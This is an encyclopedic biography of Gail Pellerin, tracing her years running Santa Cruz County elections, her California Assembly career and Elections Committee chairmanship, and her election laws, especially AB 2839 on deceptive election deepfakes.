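# Gail Pellerin: from Santa Cruz County elections official to California Assemblymember

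## Running elections in Santa Cruz County, 1993–2020

Gail Pellerin is a Democratic member of the California State Assembly, the lower house of the state's legislature, and has chaired its Elections Committee since July 2023. In 2024 she wrote a state law against election deepfakes, which are digitally made or altered audio, video or images that falsely appear to be real records of a person. She previously ran elections for 27 years in Santa Cruz County, on the coast south of San Francisco, where part of her job was answering people with false beliefs about the vote.

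### One ballot, from envelope to certified result

A California county clerk who is also registrar of voters registers the county's voters, runs its elections and counts its ballots. In *Inside Elections* (2012), a profile in the local weekly *Good Times*, Pellerin also listed printing ballots, processing petitions and keeping campaign reports among her duties. The clerk's office handles passports and marriage licences too. The Santa Cruz County Grand Jury, a panel of residents that investigates local government, followed the November 2016 election through to certification. According to its report, *Every Vote Counts* (2017), the office prepared 85 versions of the ballot covering 61 contests and measures, with 13 permanent staff, about 45 temporary workers and hundreds of volunteers.

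People who vote by mail in Santa Cruz County sign the outside of the ballot envelope. In 2020, according to the Santa Cruz County Clerk's *Ballot Security and Safety* (2020), staff ran each envelope through a machine that captured the signature, and a clerk compared it by eye with the signatures on file, which came from the voter's registration card, earlier mail ballots or driver's licence. If they did not match, a second official checked them. If that official also had doubts, the county clerk or the assistant clerk decided whether to challenge the ballot. The office then tried to reach the voter by phone or email and, failing that, mailed a form on which the voter could supply a new signature. Voters who had forgotten to sign got the same form. Both groups had until 29 November, 26 days after election day, to return it.

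Accepted ballots go to counting machines at the elections department. In 2016 those machines had no internet connection. Staff examined ballots the machines could not read to work out what the voter had meant, and remade damaged ones so the machines could read them. The canvass, the checking and tallying after election day, ends in certified results. Mail ballots keep arriving during the canvass. The law allowed ballots with an election-day postmark three business days to arrive in 2016 and 17 days in 2020. Staff also research provisional ballots, which poll workers give to people whose registration is in doubt. The grand jury described two audits, one of at least 1% of precincts, chosen at random, and one of 10% of touchscreen votes. The county has 30 days to certify the results. Anyone who wants a recount then has five days to request one and pays for it, with a refund if the outcome changes.

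Vote totals change for weeks after election night, and the Santa Cruz County Clerk's office changed its policy on publishing updates during the count. In 2004, its canvass rules said it would give no updates before certification because they took staff away from the ballots. By 2016, it was publishing a running log. The Santa Cruz County Clerk's *Canvass activities* (2016) reported 10,551 more mail ballots on 17 November and 7,209 the next day, and repeated the line "Observers are always welcome."

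The grand jury's report is the best outside evidence on how well the department worked under Pellerin, since the jurors watched most of the process themselves. They found that the county ran elections "fairly and conscientiously" and that every step in testing and securing the voting equipment required at least two people. They also found that much of the equipment was near or past the end of its useful life and that, apart from keeping key systems offline, its computer security was inadequate. Staff carried results from the offline counting system to a networked county computer on a USB drive, then plugged the same drive back in for the next update, and the jury told the department to stop doing this because it could introduce a virus.

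### From Sacramento to the clerk's office

Pellerin studied journalism at California Polytechnic State University in San Luis Obispo and worked in newspapers and radio. She told Good Times that while covering board meetings she would think, "Why don't they just do this?" By March 1985 she was a field representative for Assemblyman Rusty Areias, according to California Local, and she later worked in Sacramento for Willie Brown, the long-serving Speaker of the Assembly. She told Lookout Santa Cruz (2020), a local news site, that Brown hired her after she bluntly ordered him into a car for the airport.

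Pellerin moved to the Santa Cruz Mountains in 1992, by her own account "ready to give up the harsh political life", and became county elections manager the following year. She still used her legislative skills in the new job. In 1995 she explained to a *Santa Cruz Sentinel* reporter how the county had sped up $630,000 in state reimbursements for four special elections. "We got them to hijack a bill," she said. "Hijacking bills was my specialty." California Local later quoted these remarks.

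Pellerin became Santa Cruz County's election manager in July 1993 and took the oath as acting county clerk on 9 July 2004, according to the county's press release *County Officials Sworn In* (2004). Her predecessor as clerk, Richard Bedal, had held a combined office of clerk, recorder, treasurer and tax collector. When he retired that month, the county split up the office, and the Board of Supervisors, which governs the county, appointed Pellerin to head the new clerk's office for the rest of the term, to January 2007, according to the county's *Directory of Public Officials*. The Santa Cruz County Clerk's *County Clerks of Santa Cruz County 1850 to Present* also lists Bedal until 2004 and Pellerin from then until 2020. Her Assembly office's *Biography* and *Assemblymember Pellerin Appointed Chair of the Assembly Elections Committee* (2023) instead describe her as the county's "chief elections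 official" from 1993 until 2020. Most press accounts date her clerkship from 2004, although Good Times once gave the year as 2000.

Pellerin then won the post in 2006, 2010, 2014 and 2018, according to her answers in a *Candidate Questionnaire* for the 2022 Assembly race. She ran unopposed each time, according to a county spokesman cited in Good Times' *Santa Cruz County Clerk Gail Pellerin to Retire at End of Year* (2020). She did manage elections for 27 years, but for the first 11 she worked under a clerk who held the elective office, so "chief elections official" is a generous title for that period.

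### Machines, access and observing abroad

Lookout Santa Cruz credits Pellerin with leading the move from punch cards, on which voters pushed out small squares of card, to ballots that voters mark. This fits the timing of the county's switch to Mark-A-Vote, an optical scanning system for marked paper ballots, which it had used since 1995, according to Pellerin (2005), in *Approval of Voting Systems Modernization Plan*. But she was then two years into her time as manager and Bedal was still the clerk, so it is hard to say how much of the decision was hers. Lookout also credits her with setting up the county's election website, which the grand jury later called "a valuable and comprehensive resource", and with helping the county become one of the first places to post results online. Lookout's article is the only source for the claim about early online results, and it gives no date or comparison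 with other counties.

The federal Help America Vote Act of 2002 required every polling place to have equipment that people with disabilities could use by January 2006. For the county's 2005 purchase of new machines, a county task force voted unanimously for touchscreens at all polling places. Pellerin instead recommended that the Board of Supervisors choose paper ballots and a scanner at each site, with a single touchscreen that printed a paper record of each vote. Touchscreens throughout would have cost about $3.35 million, nearly all of the available grant money, compared with $2.3 million for her plan. She also called electronic voting "an immature technology" and reminded the board that the county had held elections during all-day power cuts.

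The board agreed despite public objections. VotersUnite (2005), a national group critical of electronic voting, reported that every member of the public who spoke at the hearing opposed the chosen vendor, Sequoia, whose system was not yet fully certified by the state and cost $171,000 more than a rival's. The critics' concerns about the machines had some merit, as California's Secretary of State withdrew approval of the Sequoia equipment in 2007 and restored it only with 39 conditions. Pellerin's preference for paper has held up better than her choice of supplier. The system the county introduced for the March 2020 primary was also paper-based, and even its accessible tablets printed a ballot, according to the Santa Cruz County Clerk.

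The day before that 2005 hearing, the state's attorney general sued the county over polling places that wheelchair users could not safely enter, some with ramps up to four times as steep as the law allowed. A biography of Pellerin published by Common Cause, a group that campaigns on voting and government, lists better physical access to polling places among her accomplishments as clerk. She joined the state's Voting Accessibility Advisory Committee in 2006 and later led it, by some accounts as co-chair. From 2010 to 2012 she was president of the California Association of Clerks and Election Officials.

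She also observed two votes in Nagorno-Karabakh, a region inside Azerbaijan that ethnic Armenians then governed as a self-declared republic. For the parliamentary election of May 2015, she travelled with a University of California team, which visited 16 polling stations together with a group of Latin American observers. Pellerin (2015), in *The Road to Democracy via the Lachin Corridor*, judged the election "fair, transparent, secure, and accurate", but noted that steps and war-damaged roads made many polling stations inaccessible to some voters. Azerbaijan had threatened to arrest the observers if they entered its territory, according to the California Association of Clerks and Election Officials' *Elections in Nagorno-Karabakh*. In February 2017 she returned for a constitutional referendum and said that it met international standards, according to Armenpress's *US, Canada observers praise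 organizational level of Nagorno Karabakh referendum*. Other international observers had warned that the vote was illegal, according to *Azerbaijan's breakaway Nagorno-Karabakh holds 'illegal' referendum* (2017). These judgements are compatible, because Pellerin was assessing how officials ran the polling stations, while the other observers objected to holding the vote at all.

### November 2020

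The pandemic and wildfires strained the election system during Pellerin's last election, in November 2020. Because of the pandemic, California mailed a ballot to every registered voter, though 72% of Santa Cruz County's voters already received theirs by mail. The county replaced its usual polling stations with voting locations open from 31 October to 3 November, and any voter in the county could use any location. A van called the VoteMobile brought voting to people displaced by that summer's wildfires and to others around the county.

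Santa Cruz County voters cast 146,857 ballots in the November 2020 election, according to the certified total reported in the Press Banner's *Santa Cruz County Elections* (2020). Turnout was just over 86%, which Pellerin said was a county record. The Santa Cruz County Clerk's *Election Summary Report* (2020) had listed 145,124 ballots, or 85.1% of registered voters, ten days after election day. Voters cast 133,782 of the certified ballots by mail, about 91%, compared with almost two-thirds in 2016. Pellerin called the election "my dream election" in an exit interview excerpted by the California Voter Foundation (2020). She retired on 30 December.

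Joe Biden led Donald Trump by 78% to 18% in the mid-November count, so no plausible error could have changed who won the county. Some voters were suspicious anyway. Pellerin had dealt for years with people convinced that her office was stealing or miscounting votes. She told Lookout Santa Cruz that her default was to show anyone who was curious exactly how the tally worked. Some people would not be placated, and there were screaming matches in which she resorted to what she called her "mom voice". A few former antagonists became close friends and appeared in a video tribute when she retired, but her daughter chose the participants, and nobody seems to have recorded how many sceptics left the office persuaded.

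Pellerin asked people who alleged fraud in 2020, "Where is the evidence?" She was speaking to The Pajaronian (2020), a Watsonville newspaper, while votes were still being counted. In 27 years, she said, the county had found one case of a local person voting someone else's ballot. A landlord had filled in a tenant's ballot, and the signature check caught it. CBS News' *Sniffing Out Election Fraud* (2020) reported that her office also looked into a man who appeared to have voted twice and passed the case to the district attorney. Pellerin argued that it is hard to change a result by cheating one ballot at a time, and easier to affect an election by suppressing the vote or putting "lies and deceit out on social media". Of her surviving statements from county office, this one comes closest to the concern behind her later legislation.

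In the same interview, Pellerin said that Trump had claimed fraud both after winning and after losing, and that "right now I think what we have is a sore loser." She had a point about the pattern, but the remark fit poorly with the "objective, nonpartisan office" she had described in 2012. Because she was in charge of counting the votes, it was unlikely to reassure a Trump voter who already doubted the count.

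Other counties had the same trouble. CalMatters (2020), a nonprofit newsroom, surveyed 54 of California's 58 registrars and found that misinformation of every kind was rampant, though registrars spent much of their time on confusion about new voting rules rather than on deliberate falsehoods. In a national survey cited by *County elections officials deploy a tool in the midterms to dispel misinformation* (2026), nearly three in four election officials were still somewhat or very concerned about false information online.

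In a viral video with at least 25,000 views, a woman said her service dog, Maggie Magoo, had registered to vote with its microchip number in place of a Social Security number and had voted by mail. Pellerin checked the registration records and called the district attorney, the sheriff's department and the federal Department of Homeland Security before ruling it out. She announced on Twitter that "a dog did NOT register and vote" in the county. The Pajaronian reported that the elections office had examined such a ballot and discounted it, but CBS News relayed Pellerin's statement that no record supported the story. Neither CalMatters nor CBS News reported any tampering with the video, which showed a real woman making a false claim. Pellerin could refute the claim because the county kept a list of who had registered and who had voted.

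## Winning an Assembly seat and chairing the Elections Committee

In March 2022, little more than a year after retiring as clerk, Pellerin entered the race for the open seat in California's 28th Assembly District on the last day for filing. According to Lookout (2022), the district combined about half of Santa Cruz County with a part of Santa Clara County that made up 70% of the district. Most of its voters therefore lived outside the county where she had run elections.

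Her campaign still relied on that experience. In a candidate statement on Ballotpedia's *Gail Pellerin*, she called herself "uniquely qualified" and cited the VoteMobile, the county's audits and longer voting hours. But her top issues were housing and homelessness, the economy and climate change, which most Democrats in the state could have run on.

California puts all candidates for a legislative seat on one primary ballot, and the top two advance to the November election regardless of party. Pellerin finished first of four in the June 2022 primary, ahead of the Republican Liz Lawler and the Democrats Rob Rennie (24.7%) and Joe Thompson (10.1%). She beat Lawler that November and again in 2024. The figures through 2024 come from Ballotpedia, and those for June 2026 come from an unofficial count in the California Secretary of State's *State Assembly District 28* (2026).

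| Election | Pellerin | Republican opponent |
|---|---|---|
| June 2022 primary | 35.9% (41,575 votes) | Liz Lawler, 29.4% |
| November 2022 | 68.0% (121,119) | Liz Lawler, 32.0% |
| March 2024 primary | 69.2% (85,600) | Liz Lawler, 30.8% |
| November 2024 | 66.9% (151,419) | Liz Lawler, 33.1% |
| June 2026 primary, as of 9 June | 71.3% (89,339) | Carol Pefley, 28.7% |

The three Democrats in the 2022 primary together won 70.7% of the vote, slightly more than Pellerin won alone that November, so the general elections mostly reflected how Democratic the district is. The primary is a better test of her own appeal, and she beat the next Democrat by 11 points after a late start. She has also done better in her home county. In June 2026 she won 80.8% in the Santa Cruz part of the district and 67.5% in the Santa Clara part, according to the California Secretary of State (2026). Santa Cruz County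 votes heavily for Democrats anyway, so the difference is not clear evidence that voters were rewarding her years as clerk.

Pellerin and Pefley both advanced to the November 2026 election. To win, Pefley needed to raise her share of the vote by more than 21 percentage points from June. The state has until 11 December to certify the results, according to CalMatters' *Live California election results* (2026).

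### How a bill passes, and what a chair controls

Any of the Assembly's 80 members can introduce a bill. The Rules Committee sends it to the policy committee that handles its subject. That committee's staff write an analysis of the problem, the existing law and the arguments on each side, and the committee holds a public hearing and votes. A bill that would cost the state money must usually also get through the Appropriations Committee. Most bills need 41 votes on the Assembly floor and then go through the same stages in the 40-member Senate, where they need 21. If the Senate changes a bill, the Assembly has to vote on the changes. The governor can then sign the bill, veto it or let it become law unsigned, and two-thirds of each house can override a veto. Most new laws take effect the following January. An urgency statute takes effect on signing but needs a two-thirds vote in each house.

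A committee chair has one vote, like every other member, but has more power over bills before the vote. The chair sets the agenda and can leave a bill off it, and oversees the staff who write the analyses. The chair also negotiates the amendments that a bill's author often has to accept to win the committee's support.

Robert Rivas made Pellerin chair of the Elections Committee in July 2023, soon after he became Speaker. He said that "27 years of experience as a County Clerk" had prepared her to make elections more accessible while keeping them secure, according to her office. She had been clerk for 16 of those years, but the statement is still good evidence that her county career got her the post. She succeeded Isaac Bryan, who had followed Marc Berman. Berman led the committee when it passed the bill making vote-by-mail permanent.

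Pellerin has also sat on the Natural Resources and Appropriations committees since her first term. Her Appropriations seat gives her a second vote on election bills that cost money. She served on Rules and on Water, Parks, and Wildlife in 2023–24, and on Business and Professions and on Privacy and Consumer Protection in 2025–26. She still chaired the Elections Committee in June 2026, according to CalMatters (2026). That legislative session ended on 30 November, and the Speaker assigns chairs again for the next one.

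### Hand counts and seized ballots

Assemblymember Gail Pellerin's office announced her first bill as "leaning on her almost three decade career" as county clerk and registrar. Two of her better-known election laws are less closely tied to the county, as both responded to events elsewhere.

The first of these, AB 969, grew out of a dispute in Shasta County, a conservative, mostly rural county in the far north of the state. In January 2023 its supervisors voted to end the county's contract with Dominion Voting Systems, a company that Trump's allies had falsely accused of switching votes in 2020. They then decided to count ballots by hand. AB 969, which Pellerin wrote, bans hand counts in regularly scheduled elections with more than 1,000 registered voters and in other elections with more than 5,000. It also stops a county from dropping a certified voting system before it has a contract for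 another. Newsom signed it in October 2023 as an urgency statute, so it applied to Shasta's election that November.

Hand counting is slow because California ballots are long. If each of the 146,857 people who voted in Santa Cruz County in November 2020 had faced 20 contests, workers would have had to read and tally almost three million choices. Tired people also make mistakes with repetitive work. Supporters of hand counting replied that the choice belonged to the county and that people who distrust machines would trust a tally they could watch. California counties must already check a sample of the machine count by hand, which offers some of that reassurance.

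AB 969 is consistent with how Pellerin ran elections in Santa Cruz, but Shasta's decision prompted the bill. The law has not settled the dispute there. In June 2026, Shasta voters approved a measure requiring hand counts and voter identification, contrary to state law, even as they appeared to vote out a registrar who promoted conspiracy theories about fraud, according to CalMatters' *Election denier likely loses job in Shasta County* (2026). State election law generally overrides county measures, so AB 969 will probably prevail if the conflict goes to court.

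AB 282, signed on 19 September 2026, makes it a felony to seize ballots, election records or certified voting technology before the elections official certifies the results. Helping with such a seizure or ordering a subordinate to carry one out is also a felony. The law was part of a package aimed mainly at the Trump administration, which had sought election records and threatened to send federal officers to polling places, according to Governor of California's *Governor Newsom signs new laws to protect California elections from Trump interference* (2026). Another bill in the package, AB 1664, requires local officials to tell the state within a day of learning of a warrant or subpoena for election records.

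A former registrar would know that if someone removes ballots during the canvass, in the weeks before certification, staff cannot finish counting or auditing them, and nobody can prove afterwards that they are the same ballots. Still, Newsom argued for the package by pointing to Washington, and AB 282 is hard to trace to anything that happened in Santa Cruz.

The new felony may also be difficult to use against federal officers, the people it was mainly meant to deter. Under the US Constitution, they are generally immune from state prosecution for acts that federal law authorises and that they reasonably think necessary to their duties. AB 282 would be easier to enforce against a local sheriff, or against a federal agent acting without legal authority. The offence covers only the period before certification, so it does not protect ballots in storage afterwards.

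### Proposition 50

Pellerin took a more partisan position in August 2025, when she endorsed Proposition 50. The measure replaced the congressional map drawn by California's independent redistricting commission with one that favoured Democrats, for elections through 2030. Democrats presented it as a response to Texas Republicans, who were redrawing their own state's map to gain seats. A video on Pellerin's Assembly website, which identified her as the elections chair, promoted the measure as the "Nation's Most Transparent Redistricting". That description fits the vote, since Californians could see the map before they approved it that November, but it doesn't fit the drafting. Opponents objected that a consultant working for Democrats had drawn the map in private, and that Californians had created the commission to keep politicians away from the maps. The Legislature put the measure on the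 ballot within a week of the map's publication.

### The slow count

The statewide primary of 2 June 2026 brought the dispute closest to Pellerin's old job as a county elections official. Counties took a week to count enough ballots for anyone to call the race for governor. In the Los Angeles mayoral race, Spencer Pratt, a former reality television star whom Trump supported, was second in the first results but fell to third five days after the election, according to R Street Institute's *Slow Vote Counting in California Primary Was Both Predictable and Avoidable*. Trump called the election "rigged" in a television interview without giving evidence. Less hostile observers also criticized the delays, including the editorial board of *The New York Times*, which said they were "damaging faith in government".

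Pellerin thought the count was "actually going really well". She told CalMatters that results on election night would require a return to in-person voting and "way earlier deadlines" for mail ballots, and that "you're going to end up disenfranchising voters." She also told *Los Angeles Times* columnist George Skelton that "elections currently are underfunded" and that the demand for speed came from media outlets that wanted to be first to call races (Skelton, 2026, *Slow vote counting creates the window for MAGA conspiracy*).

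Most of the delay comes from the many mail ballots that reach counties on election day or the day before. Nearly 90% of voters in the 2025 special election used mail ballots, compared with fewer than 60% in general elections ten years earlier. In Yolo County, near Sacramento, more than half of the ballots in the June primary were mail ballots returned on election day. Registrar Jesse Salinas estimated that the county's scanners could match only about 30% of signatures automatically, so people had to check the rest. The office was so full of boxes on election day that it had no room for more machines or workers.

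AB 5, which took effect in 2026, already requires California counties to count most ballots within 13 days but leaves the 30-day canvass in place. *California Hits Major Election Counting Milestone Under New State Law* (Weber, 2026) lists the exceptions, which include provisional ballots, ballots with signature problems, ballots that staff have to duplicate and some late arrivals. A county that needs longer for other reasons can file for an extension if it explains why.

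Critics thought this was far too little. The Cato Institute's *California Is Giving Election Deniers a Ready Excuse* called AB 5 and two other bills "ceremonial" and complained that Newsom had told counties to hurry without giving them money. The Assembly Republican Caucus asked why California takes so much longer than other states to count votes in *The New York Times, Washington Post, and Wall Street Journal Agree*. One answer is that California chose to put inclusion ahead of speed, while Florida processes ballots earlier and cuts off late arrivals, according to the Hoover Institution's *Who runs elections in California?*. Dreier and Bonin (2026) defended that choice in *California's slow vote count is a feature, not a flaw*, arguing that the system is designed to count every vote.

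Pellerin was right that earlier deadlines would have a drawback. Mail ballots postmarked by election day have seven days to arrive, but counties still rejected 93,497 for lateness in June, or 63% of all rejected mail ballots, according to KQED's *California Rejected 150,000 Mail Ballots, Marking Highest Rate Since 2014* (2026). An earlier deadline would probably increase late rejections, although some voters would adapt and mail their ballots sooner. It also wouldn't reduce the number of ballots that arrive on election day itself.

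She was less convincing when she presented speed and access as alternatives. Her warning was about election-night results, but many of the complaints were about a count that lasted for weeks, which could be shortened without taking away anyone's vote. Colorado, which also mails every voter a ballot, reports results faster. Orange County spent $4 million on new equipment and processed more than 807,000 ballots in a little over a week. A 2023 law that Pellerin wrote, AB 626, also helps. It lets counties allow voters to cast a completed mail ballot at a polling place like an ordinary ballot, so staff don't have to check the envelope and signature. Many counties say they need more state money to offer this, according to Skelton, who said he had no idea why.

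Her complaint about funding is better supported. California covered the cost of the 2021 recall and the 2025 special election, but it gives counties no regular money for elections. Salinas was told to cut $1.1 million in an election year. Colorado's state government pays 45% of the cost when a statewide decision is on the ballot, and Hawaii splits the cost of state and federal elections with its counties.

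The California Voter Foundation, a nonpartisan group, asked the state for $55.5 million to speed up vote counting. In mid-June, the Legislature's spending plan had only $5 million for voter outreach and education, according to KQED. According to GrowSF's *California Funds Faster Counts* (2026), the final budget included $29 million for county staff, equipment and technology, just over half the foundation's request, plus $10 million for voter education and $750,000 to counter election misinformation. How much Pellerin did to secure the money is unclear.

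Miller and Kimelman (2026) reported in *California election staff say this one change sped up ballot counting* that counties had counted more than 97% of ballots within ten days in November 2026, compared with 94% in 2024. County officials credited the state money, which paid for equipment and extra staff. They had an interest in saying so, and the comparison somewhat favors 2026, because midterms usually draw fewer voters than presidential elections like the one in 2024. AB 5's deadline may also have helped. Still, counting sped up without the return to in-person voting that Pellerin had warned about, which supports her view that counties were short of money. The $29 million was a one-time payment, and county officials say they cannot keep up the pace without regular funding.

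## Writing a law against deceptive election media

Pellerin introduced AB 2839 on 15 February 2024 because she expected fake images, audio and video to mislead voters in that year's elections. In a statement quoted in the Assembly Committee on Elections' staff analysis, *AB 2839* (2024), she blamed "conspiracy theorists, foreign states, online trolls, and even campaigns themselves". She argued that voters would not know which recordings to trust and would lose faith in elections. When Governor Gavin Newsom signed the bill that September, she said there was "an urgent need" for it with fewer than 50 days left before the general election, according to her office's *Governor Signs AB 2839 into Law, Enacting Protections Against Deceptive Election-Related Deepfakes* (2024).

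Pellerin gave the committee four recent cases. Deepfake videos had circulated before an election in Bangladesh, and in Slovakia a fake recording appeared to capture a conversation about rigging the vote. Ron DeSantis's presidential campaign and a group supporting him had used AI-made material featuring Donald Trump without labelling it. In New Hampshire, a robocall imitating Joe Biden's voice urged people not to vote in the January 2024 primary. Just before introducing the bill, Pellerin had cited the robocall in a CalMatters story, carried by Local News Matters, as proof that AI threatened public trust.

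None of the four cases came from California, and the analysis didn't describe any of them as involving a fake election official or voting machine. It also didn't measure their effect on voters. But such fakes were already easy to make. At a legislative hearing in June 2024, Elizabeth Howard of the Brennan Center for Justice, a law and policy institute, played a deepfake of herself. Someone without a technical background had made it over a weekend, according to the transcript in CalMatters' *Senate Standing Committee on Elections and Constitutional Amendments*.

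### The older law

California already had a law on manipulated election media, section 20010 of the Elections Code, which Marc Berman had rewritten in 2019 to address deepfakes. As it stood in 2024, it banned distributing deceptive audio or visual media of a candidate within 60 days of an election in which that candidate was running. The ban applied only if the distributor acted with malice and intended to injure the candidate's reputation or deceive a voter. Media labeled as manipulated was legal, and satire needed no label. Only the candidate depicted could sue.

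The law left large gaps. The committee's staff pointed out that it would not have stopped a candidate from doctoring a photograph to make a rally look bigger, because the fake did not misrepresent a candidate's appearance, speech or conduct. It also generally would not have covered a fake attack on the vote count that mentioned no candidate.

Section 20010 was due to expire in January 2027. On 19 September 2026, Newsom signed another Berman bill, AB 686, which amended the section and apparently extended it to 2031. The final votes were 30–6 in the Senate and 63–14 in the Assembly, according to LegiScan's *CA AB686* (2026).

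### What AB 2839 banned

AB 2839 left section 20010 in place and added a broader section, 20012, which applied to any person, committee or other entity that knowingly distributed an advertisement or "other election communication" containing materially deceptive content. Other election communications included any public message about a candidate, a ballot measure, voting or the canvass, so an unpaid social media post could qualify. The content had to be digitally made or altered so that a reasonable person would take it for real. Small edits, such as changing a photograph's brightness, did not count.

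The text of California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 2839* (2024) covered four kinds of subject, each with its own test of harm:

| What the fake showed | What it had to be reasonably likely to do | When the ban applied |
|---|---|---|
| A candidate doing or saying something they did not | Harm a candidate's reputation or chances | 120 days before an election |
| An elected official doing or saying something about a California election that they did not | Harm a candidate's reputation or chances, or falsely undermine confidence in a result | 120 days before an election |
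| An elections official doing or saying something about a California election that they did not | Falsely undermine confidence in a result | 120 days before to 60 days after |
| A voting machine, ballot, voting site or other election equipment, shown in a materially false way | Falsely undermine confidence in a result | 120 days before to 60 days after |

The last three rows covered more than candidates, and the last two protected the people and equipment that run an election. "Elections official" included temporary staff and poll workers as well as the county registrar. The committee's staff explained that the extra 60 days covered the period when counties finalize results and winners take office. But the extension did not apply to elected officials, so a fake of the governor declaring the count rigged could have broken this law a week before the election but not a week after it.

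The Legislature described these periods as "a limited time", but in a year with two statewide elections on the same dates as in 2024, the periods for election officials and equipment would cover about 300 days. Local elections could add more.

The distributor also had to act with malice, which the law defined as knowing that the content was false or recklessly disregarding whether it was true. This definition did not require an intent to fool anyone, so a comedian who made a realistic fake would meet it by knowing the content was fake.

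The law exempted satire and parody if they carried the label "This video has been manipulated for purposes of satire or parody." The label had to be at least as large as any other text and stay on screen throughout. Audio needed a spoken version at the beginning and end, and at least every two minutes in longer recordings. The ban did not cover parody that nobody would mistake for a real recording. Candidates could also publish fakes of themselves if they labelled them as manipulated. Removing a required label, or knowingly republishing the content without it, was evidence of a violation.

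Unlike section 20010, AB 2839 had no general exemption for other deceptive content that was labelled. The bill's sponsor, the California Initiative for Technology and Democracy (CITED), a project of California Common Cause, argued that disclosure was not enough and that the state had to keep the worst fakes out of circulation.

Election officials, candidates and committees taking part in the election, and anyone who saw or heard the content could sue. They could ask a court to stop distribution of the content or award damages, and courts had to give these cases priority. Plaintiffs had to prove a violation by clear and convincing evidence, a higher standard than in most civil cases. If they won an order stopping distribution, the defendant paid their legal fees. In a damages case, the loser paid the winner's fees, which gave people some reason not to bring weak claims.

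Broadcasters could show a fake in news coverage, and newspapers, magazines and online news publications could publish one, if they made clear that it was not real. A broadcaster could run a paid advertisement if federal law required it to, or if it had given the advertiser its own rules and they were consistent with the statute. Nobody could seek damages from a broadcaster or website that had not created the content. The law also imposed no liability on social media platforms, which Berman's companion bill, AB 2655, addressed.

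### A fake registrar

In its findings for AB 2839, the Legislature warned, among other dangers, of a faked clip in which an elections official appears to be "caught on tape" admitting that voting machines are insecure. Suppose someone had posted such a video of a county registrar five days after the November 2024 election.

The video looks real and shows an elections official saying something about the election that she never said. Counting is still under way, so the video could easily make people wrongly doubt the result. The post is an election communication because it is public and concerns the vote, and it falls within the 60-day period. If the person who posted the video also made it, he knew it was false, so malice is easy to establish. Someone who shared it believing it was real would be liable only if they had been reckless.

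The registrar, a losing candidate or any viewer could then ask a court to order the poster to stop distributing the video, and could seek damages from him. A television station could still show the clip while reporting that it was fake. Under section 20010, the registrar could have acted against the video only if she was also a candidate in that election.

The speed of the remedy is less certain. The law gave the case priority in court, but the registrar would still have to identify the poster and gather strong evidence while the video spread. Her office would probably have to refute the video publicly long before a judge ruled.

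AB 2839 also did not cover false claims in genuine recordings. The woman who said in 2020 that her dog had voted in Santa Cruz County could still have posted her video under the law, because the video was not faked.

### The link to Pellerin's county work

Pellerin connected the bill to her experience of elections. In *AB 2839 to defend democracy from deceptive deepfakes*, Larson quoted her recalling an election in which people "distributed door hangers which gave people the wrong polling location". She said AI made that kind of damage more sophisticated and easier to spread. In San José Spotlight's *Silicon Valley lawmaker targets AI political misinformation*, she similarly imagined a voter who goes to the wrong place, learns that the right one is miles away and gives up.

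The door hangers help explain why Pellerin cared about misinformation, but they are weak evidence of where the bill's provisions came from. She did not say when the incident happened or whether it was in Santa Cruz County. California already banned false information about where to vote, and AB 2839 dealt with media that looked like authentic records, so it probably would not have covered a plain printed notice. The findings also mentioned a deepfake robocall giving the wrong polling place, but even that would have broken the law only if it was likely to hurt a candidate or falsely undermine confidence in the result.

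The transcript of AB 2839's first hearing, CalMatters' *Assembly Standing Committee on Elections* (2024), makes the bill's connection to Pellerin's county work look even weaker. On 10 April 2024, she cited her school outreach in Santa Cruz County when she presented a civic education bill, and said she had "firsthand knowledge and experience" of the problems behind a bill on the intimidation of election workers. She did not mention her county work when she presented AB 2839, even though she described a deepfake of an official confessing to rigging votes and a mailer with false images of tampered ballots.

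The fake-official example may have come from CITED. Nearly the same sentence about an official "caught on tape" appears in a fact sheet from the Office of Assemblymember Gail Pellerin (2024), in the law's findings, and in a letter from supporters quoted in the Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 2839* (2024). Berman, who had never been a registrar, also covered fakes of election officials in his AB 2655, which CITED backed too.

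In April, Pellerin amended the bill to let election officials sue, a change that looks more like a registrar's idea. She had spent years answering Santa Cruz voters who distrusted the count, so she would have known that election officials have to respond when a false story spreads. The bill's 60-day period after the election also fits what a registrar knows about the canvass. But no source says that either provision came from her county work.

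### Objections and amendments

The committee Pellerin chaired was the first to hear the bill. The vice chair, Republican Tom Lackey, ran that part of the hearing while she presented it, and she then voted with the 6–1 majority. Although the chair oversees the committee's staff, they raised concerns about the bill in their analysis. They warned that the First Amendment protects even false statements, and that a court would probably ask whether the bill was "narrowly tailored", meaning that it restricted no more political speech than necessary. They also asked why the bill covered only digital fakes, when a convincing fake made by other means would do the same harm.

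Bill Essayli, a Republican and the only member to vote no, tested the bill with campaign examples. One was a mailer that had shown him in Donald Trump's pocket. CITED's policy director, Leora Gershenzon, replied that no reasonable person would take that literally. Essayli then asked about a picture of an opponent accepting a bag of cash from a dubious donor who had actually paid by cheque. Gershenzon said a cartoonish picture would probably be legal but a realistic one would not, and that he could make the accusation in words instead. The example was difficult because the picture would make a largely true political charge by showing an event that never happened.

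The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, objected that the bill burdened people who republished content they had not made. The First Amendment Coalition, which campaigns for free speech and open government, complained that judges would have to decide whether speech was "reasonably likely" to hurt a candidate's chances, and that people who had not been injured could sue. Film studios, booksellers and the Authors Guild also opposed the bill, according to CalMatters' *AB 2839* (2024). Supporters included Attorney General Rob Bonta, the League of Women Voters of California, the Campaign Legal Center and the state's broadcasters. After the bill became law, Common Cause's *California Initiative for Technology and Democracy (CITED) First Amendment Notes* defended it as targeting only the worst election disinformation.

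Some amendments partly addressed the critics' objections. The bill originally required that the distributor intend to influence an election. In June, Pellerin replaced that requirement with the malice test and added the tests of likely harm. The Senate Judiciary Committee's staff noted that the malice test matched the one the US Supreme Court uses when public officials sue for defamation, and called the bill "arguably narrowly tailored". Later changes protected broadcasters and platforms.

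Other amendments broadened the bill. It originally covered mailers, broadcasts, calls and texts, and the Senate extended it to the internet. The bill exempted satire and parody outright until 23 August, when the Senate required them to carry a label. That change, more than any other, exposed the law to the lawsuit that followed.

### The Harris parody and final passage

AB 2839 was five months old when a parody video imitating Kamala Harris's voice spread in July 2024, after Elon Musk shared it. The Assembly had passed the bill 59–4 in May, and Pellerin had been citing the Biden robocall since February. Some accounts nevertheless say that the parody prompted the bill.

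The parody may still have influenced the final version. Newsom responded to it by promising to sign a bill within weeks, and the August amendments required a label on satire and added the urgency clause. The timing suggests a link but doesn't prove that the parody caused either change.

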